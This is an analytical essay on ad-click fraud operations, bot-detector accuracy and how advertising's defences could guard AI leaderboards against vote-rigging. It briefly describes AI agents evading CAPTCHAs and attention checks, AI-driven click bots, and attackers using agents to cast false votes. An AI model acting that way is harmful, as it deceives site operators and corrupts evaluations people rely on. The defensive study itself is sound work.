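The takedown of the ZeroAccess botnet stopped the fraud for about three months. It also revealed who had been selling the clicks, which no filter had done. A sudden drop in a seller's traffic proved little by itself, because honest traffic also drops when an advertising campaign ends. When the researchers compared two ordinary days, they found many statistically significant changes that had nothing to do with the botnet. So they also checked how much of each seller's traffic came from parts of the internet with infected computers. Using both signs, they identified 54 sellers who depended mainly on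 ZeroAccess. Many others had mixed false clicks with real ones so thoroughly that the researchers couldn't classify them.

### Servers posing as homes

Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian who called himself the "king of fraud", used rented servers instead of infected computers. His operation, Methbot, ran on more than 2,000 of them in data centres in Texas and the Netherlands from September 2014 to December 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*.

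To get these servers past address lists, Zhukov leased more than 765,000 internet addresses, about 380 per server, and registered them in the names of major American internet providers. The databases that advertising companies relied on then showed the servers as homes and businesses across the United States. The servers also imitated people well enough to defeat simple behavioural checks. They moved a mouse, stopped videos partway through, got past CAPTCHAs and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. They loaded real ads on blank pages and falsely identified those pages as belonging to more than 6,000 publishers, including *The New York Times*.

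The victims paid more than $7 million for these ads. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* repeats a much larger estimate of $3 million to $5 million a day. At that rate, Methbot would have passed the court's total in under three days, so the estimate is hard to believe. The Justice Department didn't explain what first exposed the operation. Zhukov was arrested in Bulgaria in 2018, nearly two years after Methbot ended, and a judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison in November 2021.

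American prosecutors had also charged eight people over a larger operation, 3ve, and put the combined takings of 3ve and Methbot at more than $35 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?*. Subtracting Methbot's share leaves about $28 million for 3ve. The FBI, Google and about 20 other companies dismantled 3ve in November 2018.

The Record's *"King of fraud" sentenced to 10 years in prison* describes a botnet that used infected devices as well as data centres, so blocking just one type of address would have stopped only part of it. The security company Binary Defense reports at least 700,000 active infections. Both accounts treat Methbot and 3ve as one operation, but the infected devices were probably part of 3ve, since Methbot ran on rented servers.

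### Hijacked televisions

Later operators found a way to control home devices without infecting them one at a time. Some cheap Android TV boxes, tablets and projectors are sold with malware already installed. The company HUMAN Security exposed one such operation, BADBOX, in autumn 2023. Its control servers then shut down, and large online marketplaces removed the devices. Sellers relisted them with the model names edited out of the pictures.

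HUMAN Security kept watching what was left of the network, and in spring 2024 it found new control servers. One had been left open and held a list of malicious apps, labelled by target device. The researchers bought those devices and found the malware on them. HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (2025) calls the new operation BADBOX 2.0 and estimates that it had infected more than a million devices by January 2025, over a third of them in Brazil.

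The devices loaded ads that nobody could see, or opened hidden browser windows on game websites that the operators owned. At its peak, the hidden-ad scheme made 5 billion false offers of ad space a week. Most such offers don't lead to a sale, so this number is a poor measure of the money lost. Some ads ran inside apps that shared an internal name with a harmless app in Google's store, which made the ad requests look legitimate.

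Google closed the operators' advertising accounts, but HUMAN Security called the result a partial disruption because the factories and distributors that supplied the devices were still in business. In July 2025 Google sued the operators and reported over 10 million devices (*We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet*, 2025). The two companies may have counted differently, so the botnet didn't necessarily grow tenfold in six months. But shutting down the first BADBOX hadn't put its operators out of business.

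### Home addresses for rent

The BADBOX 2.0 operators also sold access to their victims' internet connections. A residential proxy network routes a customer's traffic through someone else's home, so the traffic reaches websites from that home's IP address instead of the customer's. KrebsOnSecurity's *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* explains that some networks add phones through games and other apps with a hidden component, often without meaningful consent.

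One BADBOX 2.0 group charged $13.64 for 5 gigabytes of traffic through home addresses. If loading a page takes one megabyte, that is about a quarter of a cent per page. At that rate, the 44,000 battles in the earlier leaderboard example would cost about $120. An address list can't do much about this, because each address belongs to a real household whose members may be browsing the same site.

In January 2026 Google seized the domains of IPIDEA, one of the largest of these networks, cutting the number of devices available to its operators by millions, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that more than 550 hacking and espionage groups had used IPIDEA's addresses in a single week that month. Less than six months later, Google and the FBI acted against another network,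 NetNut, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026). Customers who lose one supplier can evidently still find others.

### Software that finds the ads

Some hijacked TV boxes are disguised as phones. Pedro Falé, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, discovered this when his team registered an expired web domain that H96-brand boxes were still reporting to. Many of the devices identified themselves as Samsung or Xiaomi phones but had television apps installed. In *The Fuyao Enterprise*, Falé traces the scheme to a Chinese company, the Fengwo Group, and says it had escaped public research for several years.

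A box rented out its owner's internet connection while the television was on, and when the television was off, the box visited websites full of AI-generated articles and clicked on their ads. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) adds that these sites showed ads only to visitors that matched the false phone profiles, so an inspector using an ordinary computer would have seen no ads.

Older click bots followed scripts that broke whenever a website changed its layout. Fuyao's software also used an image-recognition model that could find ads, menus and buttons on an unfamiliar page. Its developers had written code that let GPT-4o, a general AI model, decide where to click, but they seem to have abandoned it, possibly because of the cost. Westwood's survey-answering agent cost about 5 cents per survey, while Falé assumes that Fuyao earned 10 cents per click. A click takes less work than a survey, but a small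 model running on the victim's own device is cheaper still. Someone rigging a vote can afford more. The bettor in the earlier example could spend $25,000 on a campaign, or about 57 cents on each of 44,000 battles.

Falé estimates that the roughly 38,000 boxes he could see earned about $47,500 a day, assuming each made 10 paid clicks and earned another 25 cents from ad views. If ad networks rejected 35% of this activity and only 70% of the ad spaces were filled, the total would be about $22,000. The number of boxes is also uncertain. He may have counted some twice because their identities changed, but the expired domain covered only older models from one brand.

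### What made fraud harder

Perfect detection isn't necessary if fraud costs more than it earns. The three operations with usable figures earned very different amounts per machine:

| Operation | Machines | Money per day | Per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroAccess | 1.9 million infected computers | about $100,000 in estimated losses | 5 cents |
| Methbot | 2,000 rented servers | about $8,000 on average | $4 |
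| Fuyao | 38,000 TV boxes | about $47,500 in assumed revenue | $1.25 |

These comparisons are rough because the ZeroAccess figure is what advertisers lost, and the operators received only part of it. But Zhukov paid for his servers and addresses out of his $4, while the other two groups used machines and electricity that their victims paid for. Making servers or addresses more expensive would therefore hurt an operator like Zhukov much more than one with a botnet. Reducing what each false click earns affects both. The discounts on ZeroAccess traffic reduced those earnings, although its operators apparently still found a million clicks a day worth making.

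These cases partly support the common view that a detector becomes less useful once cheats can test themselves against it. Zhukov knew which address databases the industry trusted and put false entries in them. The BADBOX operators changed their servers after HUMAN Security exposed the first ones. But none of the accounts describes fraudsters repeatedly testing a secret filter. The discounts also kept working even though Google had explained them publicly, because avoiding them takes real purchases.

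Operators' mistakes gave researchers much of their best evidence. The ZeroAccess malware looked up web domains that it didn't need, so Pearce and colleagues registered some of them and collected the requests. BADBOX 2.0's operators left their list of apps on an open server, and Fuyao's software was reporting to an expired domain. Click filters may still be useful, because a scheme that they stop on its first day never becomes large enough for anyone to write about.

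The ads.txt check on sellers arrived in 2017, after Methbot had ended, but it would have blocked one part of that scheme. A buyer who consulted *The New York Times*'s ads.txt file would have seen that Zhukov's company had no right to sell the newspaper's ad space. The check would not have stopped Fuyao, whose operators owned their websites and sold the space through real accounts, registered to shell companies, with Google and the advertising company Taboola. In 2014, Pearce and colleagues doubted that ad networks could make every seller identify its sources. They found chains of up to 13 web domains between a click and the advertiser, and every company in the chain earns more if false clicks get through.

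Takedowns and arrests can stop an operation that filters only make less profitable, but the effect often fades. One study reviewed in *Marked for Disruption* (2021) found that most botnet takedowns had little effect after six weeks. The ZeroAccess botnet stayed inactive for longer, while BADBOX returned larger than before.

Repeated takedowns may also achieve less each time. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examines police action against websites that sell attacks on other sites. The first wave cut visits to the seized sites by 80% to 90%, but replacements soon drew about 5,000 visits a day, compared with 20,000 to 25,000 before. A second wave cut visits to the replacements by 70%, but they recovered within two weeks. Customers have to be able to find these sites, so the sites lose business when their addresses change. A click-fraud operator doesn't lose customers this way, so an arrest like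 Zhukov's may matter more than a takedown.

### Bots with real customers

Advertisers can no longer assume that automated visitors never buy anything, because some AI agents shop for real people. KrebsOnSecurity's *Web Fraud 2.0* (2026) describes the growing popularity of AI agents with access to their users' computers, files and online accounts that can automate almost any task. A shop that blocks all automation loses orders placed through agents. If it lets agents in, fraudsters who used to pose as people can pose as shoppers' agents instead.

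Agents could identify themselves by name, as search engines' bots do, but any program can copy a name. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would add a digital signature that is much harder to fake. The company behind an agent keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and a website uses the published key to check which company's agent sent them. The website can then allow the agent, block it or leave its clicks out of an advertiser's bill.

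A signature shows who operates an agent but not why it is visiting a site. A dishonest site owner could send a signed agent to click the ads on their own site, though the company running the agent could notice and close the owner's account. Fraudsters can also leave their bots unsigned and keep passing them off as people, so websites would still need their other defences.

Deciding whether to accept signed agents is simpler for leaderboards than for shops. If an agent decides which answer is better, its vote is false, even if a real person asked it to vote and it identifies itself correctly. A leaderboard could reject every signed agent and lose very few real opinions, mainly those of people who choose an answer themselves and have an agent submit the vote. It would still have to detect unsigned agents.

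## How much false traffic do the detectors catch?

Most companies, like Google in 2006, can't measure their detection rate because they have no sample of traffic they know to be false. A company that removes 1% of its traffic may be catching nearly all of the false traffic or only a tenth of it.

Even a much better detector than the one in Arena's early trial can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags when few accounts are false. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are false, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest ones. It flags 900 false accounts and 1,980 honest ones, so about 31% of the flagged accounts are false. If 10,000 of the accounts were false, the same detector would flag 9,000 false accounts and 1,800 honest ones, so about 83% of the flagged accounts would be false.

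An operator who knows both error rates can work back to the true share of false accounts, *p*:

$$p = \frac{r - f}{t - f}$$

Here *r* is the share of accounts flagged, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The detector in the first example flags 2.88% of accounts, which gives 0.88 divided by 88, or 1%. This calculation requires *t* and *f* as well as the share flagged.

Detection companies often advertise their "accuracy", the share of verdicts that are right, but this can be even less informative. In the first example, a program that labeled every account honest would be 99% accurate without catching any dishonest ones.

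### A test with nonsense ads

In 2012, Dave and Guha's team found a way to estimate how many clicks were false without judging each one. They signed up with ten ad networks as three advertisers, with ads about a celebrity, yoga and lawnmowers. Their 216 ads appeared 26 million times and drew 85,000 clicks.

Some visitors who clicked an ad went straight to the advertiser's page. Others first had to wait five seconds or click a link on another page, which should deter uninterested visitors more than interested ones. The researchers counted how many visitors then stayed for at least five seconds and moved the mouse. They also ran a bluff copy of each ad, with five random words as its text.

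Suppose 1,000 visitors go straight to the advertiser's page and 100 of them stay. Another 250 arrive through the extra page, and 50 of those stay. The nonsense ad, shown equally often, sends 50 visitors through the extra page, so about 200 of the 250 are probably genuine, and a quarter of those 200 stayed. If genuine visitors are equally likely to stay whichever way they arrive, the 100 who stayed after going straight to the page were also a quarter of the genuine visitors in their group. That group therefore had about 400 genuine visitors and about 600 false clicks.

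For the yoga and lawnmower ads, the estimates were close to the share of search clicks that Google and Bing had already declined to charge for. This is only weak evidence that their filters worked, because the researchers assumed the filters worked and used the match to check their own method. For the celebrity ad, the researchers found at least 48 charged clicks from sites associated with malware that hijacks searches.

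Mobile networks looked much worse. One charged for more than a third of clicks even though over 95% of its visitors left within a second. On another, people or bots clicked the nonsense ad about as often as the real one. But the method needs about 25 visitors who stay, and the mobile ads attracted fewer than 20, so the researchers called these results inconclusive.

The nonsense ads also gave a rough detection rate. The researchers investigated 26% of the clicks on these ads from reputable networks and found that all of them were fraudulent. The networks had typically discounted only 6% to 20% of clicks. Even if every discounted click was among those the researchers investigated, the networks caught only 23% to 77% of the confirmed fraud. If nearly all clicks on the nonsense ads were false, the networks caught 6% to 20% of them.

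### Bots bought for a test

A more direct method is to buy false traffic. Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FP-Inconsistent*, bought visits from 20 services that advertised realistic traffic. They gave each service its own secret web address, so they knew which service sent each request. Between September and November 2023, they recorded 507,080 requests and ran two commercial detectors on all of them.

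DataDome caught 55% of the requests and BotD caught 47%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two miss rates, but its results for individual services support these figures.) DataDome advertised an accuracy of 99% and BotD 99.5%. The advertised figures poorly predicted how the products would do against bots sold as undetectable, though they could still be true for ordinary websites, where most visitors are easy to classify.

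The averages also hide large differences between services. BotD caught 99.98% of one service's requests and none from three others. DataDome's detection rate ranged from 3% to 97%. Three services supplied nearly half of all the requests, so a different mix of purchases could have changed both averages considerably.

About 83% of the requests came from networks publicly listed as ones that bots often use. Blocking all the listed networks would have stopped more of this traffic than either product did. The researchers suspect that commercial detectors don't rely on such lists because real people use the same networks. A list of individual suspicious addresses covered only 16% of the requests.

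The researchers then wrote their own rules, which look for contradictions in what a visitor's browser reports. These caught 48% of the requests that DataDome had missed and 45% of those that BotD had missed, raising the combined detection rates to about 77% and 71%. To check for false alarms, they sent students to the site. The rules wrongly flagged about 3% of the students' 2,206 requests, perhaps because some students had changed how their browsers identified themselves.

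A false-positive rate of 3% is high for a site where bots are rare. If 1% of requests were false, DataDome and the new rules together would flag about four genuine requests for every false one.

### The dispute over harmless bots

The most contested recent test used bots that visit websites for research or security, not fraud. In March 2025, Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* examined several years of records from three such bots. HTTP Archive's bot identifies itself and has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013. The bot from URLScan.io, a security tool, normally looks like an ordinary browser. Adalytics didn't name the company behind the third bot.

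Some websites use a tool from Integral Ad Science that labels each visitor as valid or invalid. Adalytics found that the tool caught 23% of visits from URLScan.io's disguised bot, in a sample covering more than 1,200 websites between 2019 and 2024. It caught 84% of visits from HTTP Archive's bot, which identifies itself as a bot.

The tool sometimes gave inconsistent results for the same bot, so these rates are less exact than they look. During one visit to a Swiss news site, it checked a bot 57 times and labeled it invalid 40 times and valid 17 times.

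Integral Ad Science replied that it had flagged HTTP Archive's traffic as invalid and had classified URLScan.io's as either invalid or "reduced value", a category that isn't necessarily invalid. It said it avoids false alarms by waiting for enough evidence before blocking an address, and that outsiders can't see its final decisions. This could explain why a first label was wrong, but the company didn't publish a detection rate to compare with the 23%.

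DoubleVerify, a rival verification firm, checked the 115 examples in the report. It found no sign of its own technology in 62 of them and no longer had the data for another 10. DoubleVerify (2025) says it caught the bots in all of the remaining 43, but only after the ads had appeared. In the 27 examples from 2024, the filter that stops advertisers from buying such ads in the first place was not in use.

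DoubleVerify's perfect score on 43 examples is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%, and the company scored the test itself. It also reports that in further tests it caught all traffic from known bots and known data centres after ads had appeared. Its filter is less effective before an ad appears, when DoubleVerify says it cuts the share of ads shown to declared bots by 75% to 98%, depending on the customer's settings.

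DoubleVerify's main objection was that advertisers don't pay for ads shown to bots it finds later, because it removes those views from the count used for billing. Adalytics had written that log files and invoices "suggested" that advertisers had been billed for ads shown to declared bots. AdExchanger, a trade publication, saw log files from a DoubleVerify customer that also recorded ads shown to HTTP Archive's bot. Those files support Adalytics' claim that ads reached declared bots, but they don't show who paid for them.

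Adalytics also saw ads reach bots through companies that had announced partnerships with HUMAN Security. We can't infer HUMAN's detection rate from this, because those companies may have ignored its warnings. Adalytics acknowledged this possibility and said it was making no claims about fault or the overall scale of the problem.

Stopping declared bots is technically easy. When Adalytics used an ordinary browser that identified itself as HTTP Archive's bot, Reuters' website blocked it and several magazine sites showed it no ads. *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* did show it ads. DoubleVerify pointed out that one publisher Adalytics had praised for blocking declared bots still showed ads to URLScan.io.

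In April 2026, a federal judge in Maryland allowed most of DoubleVerify's lawsuit against Adalytics to proceed, including claims of defamation and false advertising (MediaPost, *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*). Adalytics had argued that it never said or implied that DoubleVerify's customers paid for specific ads shown to bots (MediaPost, *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*). The judge thought readers could reasonably take the sentence about invoices to refer to DoubleVerify.

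The ruling doesn't settle who is right about detection, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiff's allegations would support a claim if they were true. According to a law blog summary, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor* (2026), DoubleVerify didn't allege that most of the disputed statements were literally false. DoubleVerify had also conceded that its earlier filter doesn't stop every bot, though it said the filter removes 99% of unwanted general invalid traffic.

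### Puzzles for people and machines

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle designed to be easy for people and hard for software. Recent tests suggest that general AI agents still find many of them difficult. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 types of modern puzzle without training them for the task, and OpenAI's o3 did best. *CaptchaMind* (2026) puts the best success rate at around 40%, far below the human rate.

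The o3 agent was also expensive, at $66.40 for a full sequence of puzzles. If a sequence contained one puzzle of each type, that would be about $3.30 per attempt and $8.30 per correct answer. Cheaper models, such as DeepSeek-V3, solved fewer puzzles but gave better value. These prices and success rates date from May 2025, and people now use agents that run on newer models.

A later test, *HLL* (2026), still found serious weaknesses in eight leading agents when it tried them on several kinds of interactive puzzle. Their success rates varied sharply by kind of puzzle and fell when the puzzles were harder or appeared on cluttered pages. The rates fell further when the test also checked whether the agent had reached its answer through a valid series of actions. A site can therefore get more protection from a CAPTCHA by recording how a visitor solves it as well as checking the answer.

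These results apply to general agents, which aren't necessarily what an attacker would use. Methbot got past CAPTCHAs a decade ago, and DoubleVerify says URLScan.io can solve them too. An attacker can also pay people to solve puzzles that only people can solve.

CAPTCHAs can also drive real visitors away. In the study by Dave and colleagues, 29% of the people and bots who clicked on the celebrity ad got through a page that asked them to click a link, 13% waited out the five-second delay, and only 4% got past a CAPTCHA. About the same share got past the CAPTCHA after clicking on the nonsense ad, so it was deterring visitors whether or not they were interested. The researchers concluded that it was unsuitable for telling interested visitors from uninterested ones.

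### Why estimates of fraud differ so much

Published estimates of false traffic range from a fraction of a percent to about half:

| Source of estimate | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, Akamai and Imperva | All automated visits to websites, including harmless ones | 40% to 50% |
| The company behind the *Parade* and *Men's Journal* websites | Bot and data-centre visits to its own sites | 25% to 30%, at times over 40% |
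| Association of National Advertisers, 2017 | Ads shown to bots in the worst-affected advertiser's campaign | 37% |
| DoubleVerify | Clicks by AI bots in campaigns without protection | 15% |
| DoubleVerify | Fraud and sophisticated invalid traffic, by region and type of device | 0.2% to 0.9% |

Part of the difference comes from how each source defines false traffic. Invalid traffic includes harmless bots, so growth in those bots can look like growth in fraud. DoubleVerify (2025) reported that general invalid traffic rose 86% in the second half of 2024 from a year earlier. It linked 16% of that traffic to bots from legitimate AI tools, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

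DoubleVerify's two figures also measure different things. According to PPC Land, the 15% is a share of clicks. Bots can make a small share of visits but a much larger share of clicks, because people rarely click on ads. For example, if bots account for 0.5% of ad views and click on 3.5% of the ads they load, while people click on 0.1%, bots will make 15% of the clicks.

The choice of sample affects the results just as much. The 2017 study by the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade group, covered about ten billion ads bought by 49 of its members over two months. The 37% figure is for only one of those members, so it shows how badly an advertiser can be affected, not what is typical. Dave and colleagues found differences of up to 20% between the celebrity and lawnmower ads, even on search networks with good filters.

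DoubleVerify's low rates come from traffic it measures for its customers, some of whom filter out bots before buying ads. The 15% comes from media without such protection. PPC Land also reports that DoubleVerify's rate for desktop computers in North America fell by 48% in a year, to 0.9%. This could mean that there was less fraud or that the detector missed more of it. If the detector made no false alarms, a reported rate of 0.9% would mean a true rate of 0.9% if it caught all the fraud, but 9% if it caught only a tenth.

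Estimates of the money lost are even less reliable, because they also depend on guesses about prices and undetected fraud. In 2019 Juniper Research estimated that ad fraud cost $51 million a day, or nearly $19 billion a year, and forecast a rise to $100 billion a year by 2023. The World Federation of Advertisers, another trade group, forecast losses of more than $50 billion a year by 2025, about half of Juniper's forecast for two years earlier. Adalytics quoted both forecasts as background to its report on harmless bots, and DoubleVerify objected that Juniper's figure covers only deliberate fraud.

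Most publishers of these figures have a commercial interest in them. DoubleVerify had revenue of $205.6 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*). A high rate of bots in unprotected campaigns and a low rate among its customers both help it sell protection. It produced the 15% figure while testing a new product for detecting AI bots. Adalytics sells a competing service, so it benefits when advertisers doubt the existing firms. In September 2026, BidSwitch, which connects more than 200 advertising platforms, began offering Adalytics' audits free to the platforms that supply ad space (Rijo, 2026, *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*).

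Ad networks have the opposite incentive, since a low estimate reassures the advertisers who pay them. Dave and colleagues thought networks tended to underestimate false clicks. These incentives are a reason to put more trust in tests where someone else supplied the bots, though they don't make any figure wrong.

### General and sophisticated traffic

Detectors find most general invalid traffic, at least when they can check it after an ad has appeared. DoubleVerify's claim that it catches all declared bots afterwards is plausible, but no outsider has published a check of it. Catching bots in time to stop the ad is harder. The best independent figure is Adalytics's 84%, which covers only one company's tool and one declared bot.

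Sophisticated invalid traffic has no single detection rate, partly because companies disagree about what counts as sophisticated. DoubleVerify classified most of the URLScan.io examples it checked as general invalid traffic, but said in the same reply that it often classifies visits from URLScan.io as sophisticated. A company could raise its detection rate for sophisticated traffic by moving easily detected cases into that category.

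Independent tests on bots that posed as ordinary visitors found detection rates of 23%, 47% and 55%. These were relatively easy cases, because URLScan.io wasn't trying to steal anything and most of the requests that Venugopalan and colleagues bought came from networks already on public lists. The tests didn't cover infected home computers or workers paid to click, which the detectors probably catch less often.

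## Which of advertising's defences would work on votes?

A filter that catches half of all false clicks can ruin an ad fraudster, because it halves the scheme's income and leaves its costs unchanged. The same filter would protect a leaderboard much less. Someone who needs 290 false wins to raise a model by 5 points can cast 580 false votes and let the site discard half of them. Home internet addresses for the extra battles would cost only about $120.

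At 10 cents a click, the value used earlier for the ZeroAccess botnet, 290 false clicks are worth $29. An ad fraudster needs many thousands of them, so detectors have a lot of activity to search for patterns. A few hundred false votes can change a rank, but rigging votes also takes a lot of activity, about 150 battles for every useful vote in the same example. A leaderboard that borrows advertising's filters should therefore apply them to every battle, including those that end without a vote.

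Advertisers can check whether clicks lead to sales, but nothing a visitor does after voting shows whether the preference was sincere. Arena's board for AI agents is a partial exception, because it records whether an agent's commands worked.

Advertisers also lose money on false clicks, so they press for refunds and audits. False votes push rival developers down the ranking and may lead readers to choose a worse model, but nobody pays for them directly. A refund repairs most of the harm from a false click, even months later, whereas a corrected ranking may come after the press has reported the wrong one or, as with Spotify's chart, after bets have paid out.

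A leaderboard can filter more strictly than an ad network. Discarding a genuine click costs someone money, but discarding an honest vote only makes the results slightly less precise, as long as the people wrongly excluded have much the same tastes as everyone else. Removing a random 10% of honest votes, for example, widens the margins of error by about 5%.

### Filters in layers

Ad networks filter clicks quickly at first, then look for subtler patterns and have people investigate them. This approach would suit votes well. The quick filters can be strict. In a small experiment described in *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot, then asked people at a conference and online to compare the chatbots. They counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and dropped every vote from browsers that mostly failed this check. Together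 with other filtering, this removed 394 of 1,685 votes in the first round and 125 of 1,444 in the second. Losing 23% of the votes, as in the first round, widens the margins of error by about 14%.

A minimum reading time stops careless clicking, but a bot can wait. With a one-minute wait before each vote, 290 false votes would take less than five hours.

In the test of bought bot traffic described earlier, blocking every network that bots often use would have stopped more requests than either commercial detector did. A leaderboard could let visitors from these networks chat but leave their votes out of its scores. This would bias the ranking if people in some countries or workplaces mostly connect through these networks, and it wouldn't stop attackers who rent home IP addresses.

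Slower checks can compare groups of voters, much as advertisers compare sales from different websites. For example, a model might have 3,000 votes, 2,000 of them from established accounts that chose it 60% of the time. If newer accounts chose it 66% of the time, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 500 comparisons. About 150 false votes could cause that gap and would raise the model's score by about 15 points. A smaller campaign would probably escape detection. Fifty false votes would still add 5 points, but newer accounts would choose the model only 62% of the time, which could easily happen by chance. Even a large gap is only a reason to investigate, because a new model can attract new users who honestly like it.

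### Links between accounts

Linking accounts is especially useful against vote-rigging because an attacker can use each account only once or twice. If 20 accounts each vote for the same model, in battles it would normally win half the time, no single vote looks odd. But if the operator finds that all 20 share a device, the chance that an honest person would have chosen that model every time is about one in a million. The operator has to find the shared device before comparing the votes, because a search through millions of votes for accounts that agree will find some that agree by chance.

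Ad networks can use payment details to detect fraud, but leaderboards can't. A dishonest site owner must give the network an account that can receive money, and several sites paid through one account probably have one owner. Voters receive nothing, so a leaderboard has to rely on IP addresses, devices and timing, as TTS Arena does. But fans in one office or university can share an IP address and favour the same model without coordinating.

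### Comparisons with a known answer

Disagreement with other voters is poor evidence of cheating, because honest voters also disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and unlimited time. Their agreement was mostly below 12 and never above 28, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. A planted comparison avoids this problem because the operator already knows which answer is better.

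Bluff ads work in a similar way to the test questions that employers of crowd workers have long used. The *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* from Appen, a company that supplies data for training AI, describes using test questions as an entry quiz, during the work, or both. Appen also stops workers from submitting more work once they have seen every test question in a job, according to its *Quality Management*.

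Researchers have tried this with volunteers too. In *Perceived Performance of Webpages In the Wild* (2017), unpaid visitors compared pairs of videos of web pages loading. Each session included five pairs with an obvious answer, and visitors could get one wrong and still pass. Someone choosing at random among "left", "right" and "equal" would pass about 4.5% of the time.

Ordinary test questions catch people who don't pay attention. A planted comparison can catch someone promoting a model only if it tempts them to vote for that model. The operator could write a plainly worse answer in the model's usual style and see who votes for it.

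As an illustration, suppose an honest voter picks the worse answer 10% of the time and a rigging voter picks it 95% of the time. Each such pick is 9.5 times as likely to come from a rigging voter, so it multiplies the odds of rigging by 9.5. If the operator starts with a 1% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 99, three picks give

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{99} \times \left(\frac{0.95}{0.10}\right)^3 \approx 8.7$$

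which is a probability of about 90%. One pick would raise the suspicion only to 9%, and two to 48%.

If 100,000 people each faced three of these tests and 1,000 of them were rigging votes, about 857 of the riggers and 99 of the honest voters would pick the worse answer all three times. The detector in the earlier base-rate example caught 900 false accounts but also flagged 1,980 honest ones.

Honest voters may make mistakes less often than the 10% assumed in the illustration. *RSI Arena* included battles with one off-topic answer, and voters passed 100 of 102 in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second, an error rate of about 3%. At that rate, two wrong picks would raise a 1% suspicion to 91%. But an off-topic answer is easier to reject than a relevant one that is merely worse, and some of these voters were attending an AI research conference. The experiment didn't test people trying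 to promote a model, so it provides no evidence for the 95%.

The calculation assumes that an honest voter's mistakes are unrelated to each other. If 1% of honest voters liked the model's style so much that they picked its answer 80% of the time even when that answer was bad, about 500 of them would fail all three tests. The probability that a flagged person was rigging votes would then fall from 90% to about 59%.

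### What crowd work teaches about test questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that test questions for preference data need near-certain answers and must look like ordinary tasks. They suggest using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred. To find suitable ones, they selected the answer pairs on which a reward model was most confident. On most of six datasets, the model's choices for the top tenth of pairs by confidence matched the human labels more than 90% of the time. In a trial with 90 paid raters, the hidden questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than questions that openly told the rater which answer to choose.

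Their mathematical analysis also shows that adding test questions improves monitoring more slowly than ordinary statistics would predict, because a more precise test lets a worker who knows the pass mark safely do just enough to pass.

Workers may also find ways to pass the tests without doing the task. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) studied 26 workers with a suspicious record and recommended that data in a video file never reveal the expected answer. Its redesigned tests rejected 38.8% of submissions, and the remaining workers passed a second, hidden set of tests 97.5% of the time. With the old tests, workers gave lightly compressed video an average score of −1.92 relative to the original video. With the new ones, the average was −0.09, close to the zero that theory predicts for compression people can't see.

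*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) found that cooperating workers can recognise a small, reused set of test questions, and that larger or constantly changing sets would be harder to recognise but cost more.

### Would planted comparisons work on Arena?

Most accounts vote too rarely to meet many planted battles. In the early data that Chiang and colleagues published, the average user had cast 2.7 votes. If Arena planted 5% of its battles, a user would need about 60 battles, on average, to meet three planted ones. Those planted battles would also have to imitate the model the attacker was targeting. If Arena divided them equally among 20 leading models, an attacker would need about 1,200 battles, on average, to meet three imitations of that model. Of accounts that each started 100 battles, roughly 1 in 500 would meet three such imitations.

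Planted comparisons could still show how much rigging there was without identifying who did it. If voters picked the worse answer 12% of the time when it imitated one model, but 10% when it imitated the others, the earlier formula for finding the true share of false accounts would put the share of false votes in that model's tests at about 2.4%. With 5,000 tests of the model, such a gap would very rarely arise by chance. Arena could also compare the figures before and after filtering to see how many of these false votes its filters removed.

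Careful attackers read the answers and can withhold their vote from the chosen model when its answer is plainly worse. They give up few votes this way, because a model close to first place seldom gives such an answer. AI agents can do this too, as Westwood's survey agent showed by passing nearly all of its attention questions.

Honest users would see bad answers too. If Arena planted bad answers in 5% of its battles, about one in seven people who started three battles would see at least one. Someone who had asked about a medicine might believe the bad answer. Arena also names both models after each vote. If it named the imitated model, it would unfairly damage its developer's reputation. If it disclosed the test instead, attackers could collect examples and learn to recognise planted answers.

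These problems are smaller in paid rating work. Paid raters can expect tests, often judge hundreds of pairs, and usually work on material that the operator can prepare in advance. Planted comparisons therefore protect training data better than they protect a public leaderboard, although they would mainly catch careless or biased raters, not those who use a good chatbot.

### Publishing a ranking after the checks

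Arena could extend its "preliminary" label to every new score until the slower checks had finished. This would warn readers, but a betting market could still pay out on a preliminary score unless its rules excluded such scores.

A delay would work without the markets' cooperation. If the public board counted only votes that were at least seven days old, Arena would have a week to find a campaign before it affected a published rank. Someone who noticed a close race two days before a betting deadline could no longer change the result. Attackers would also have to wait a week to see whether their votes had moved the ranking, which would slow learning the filters by trial and error.

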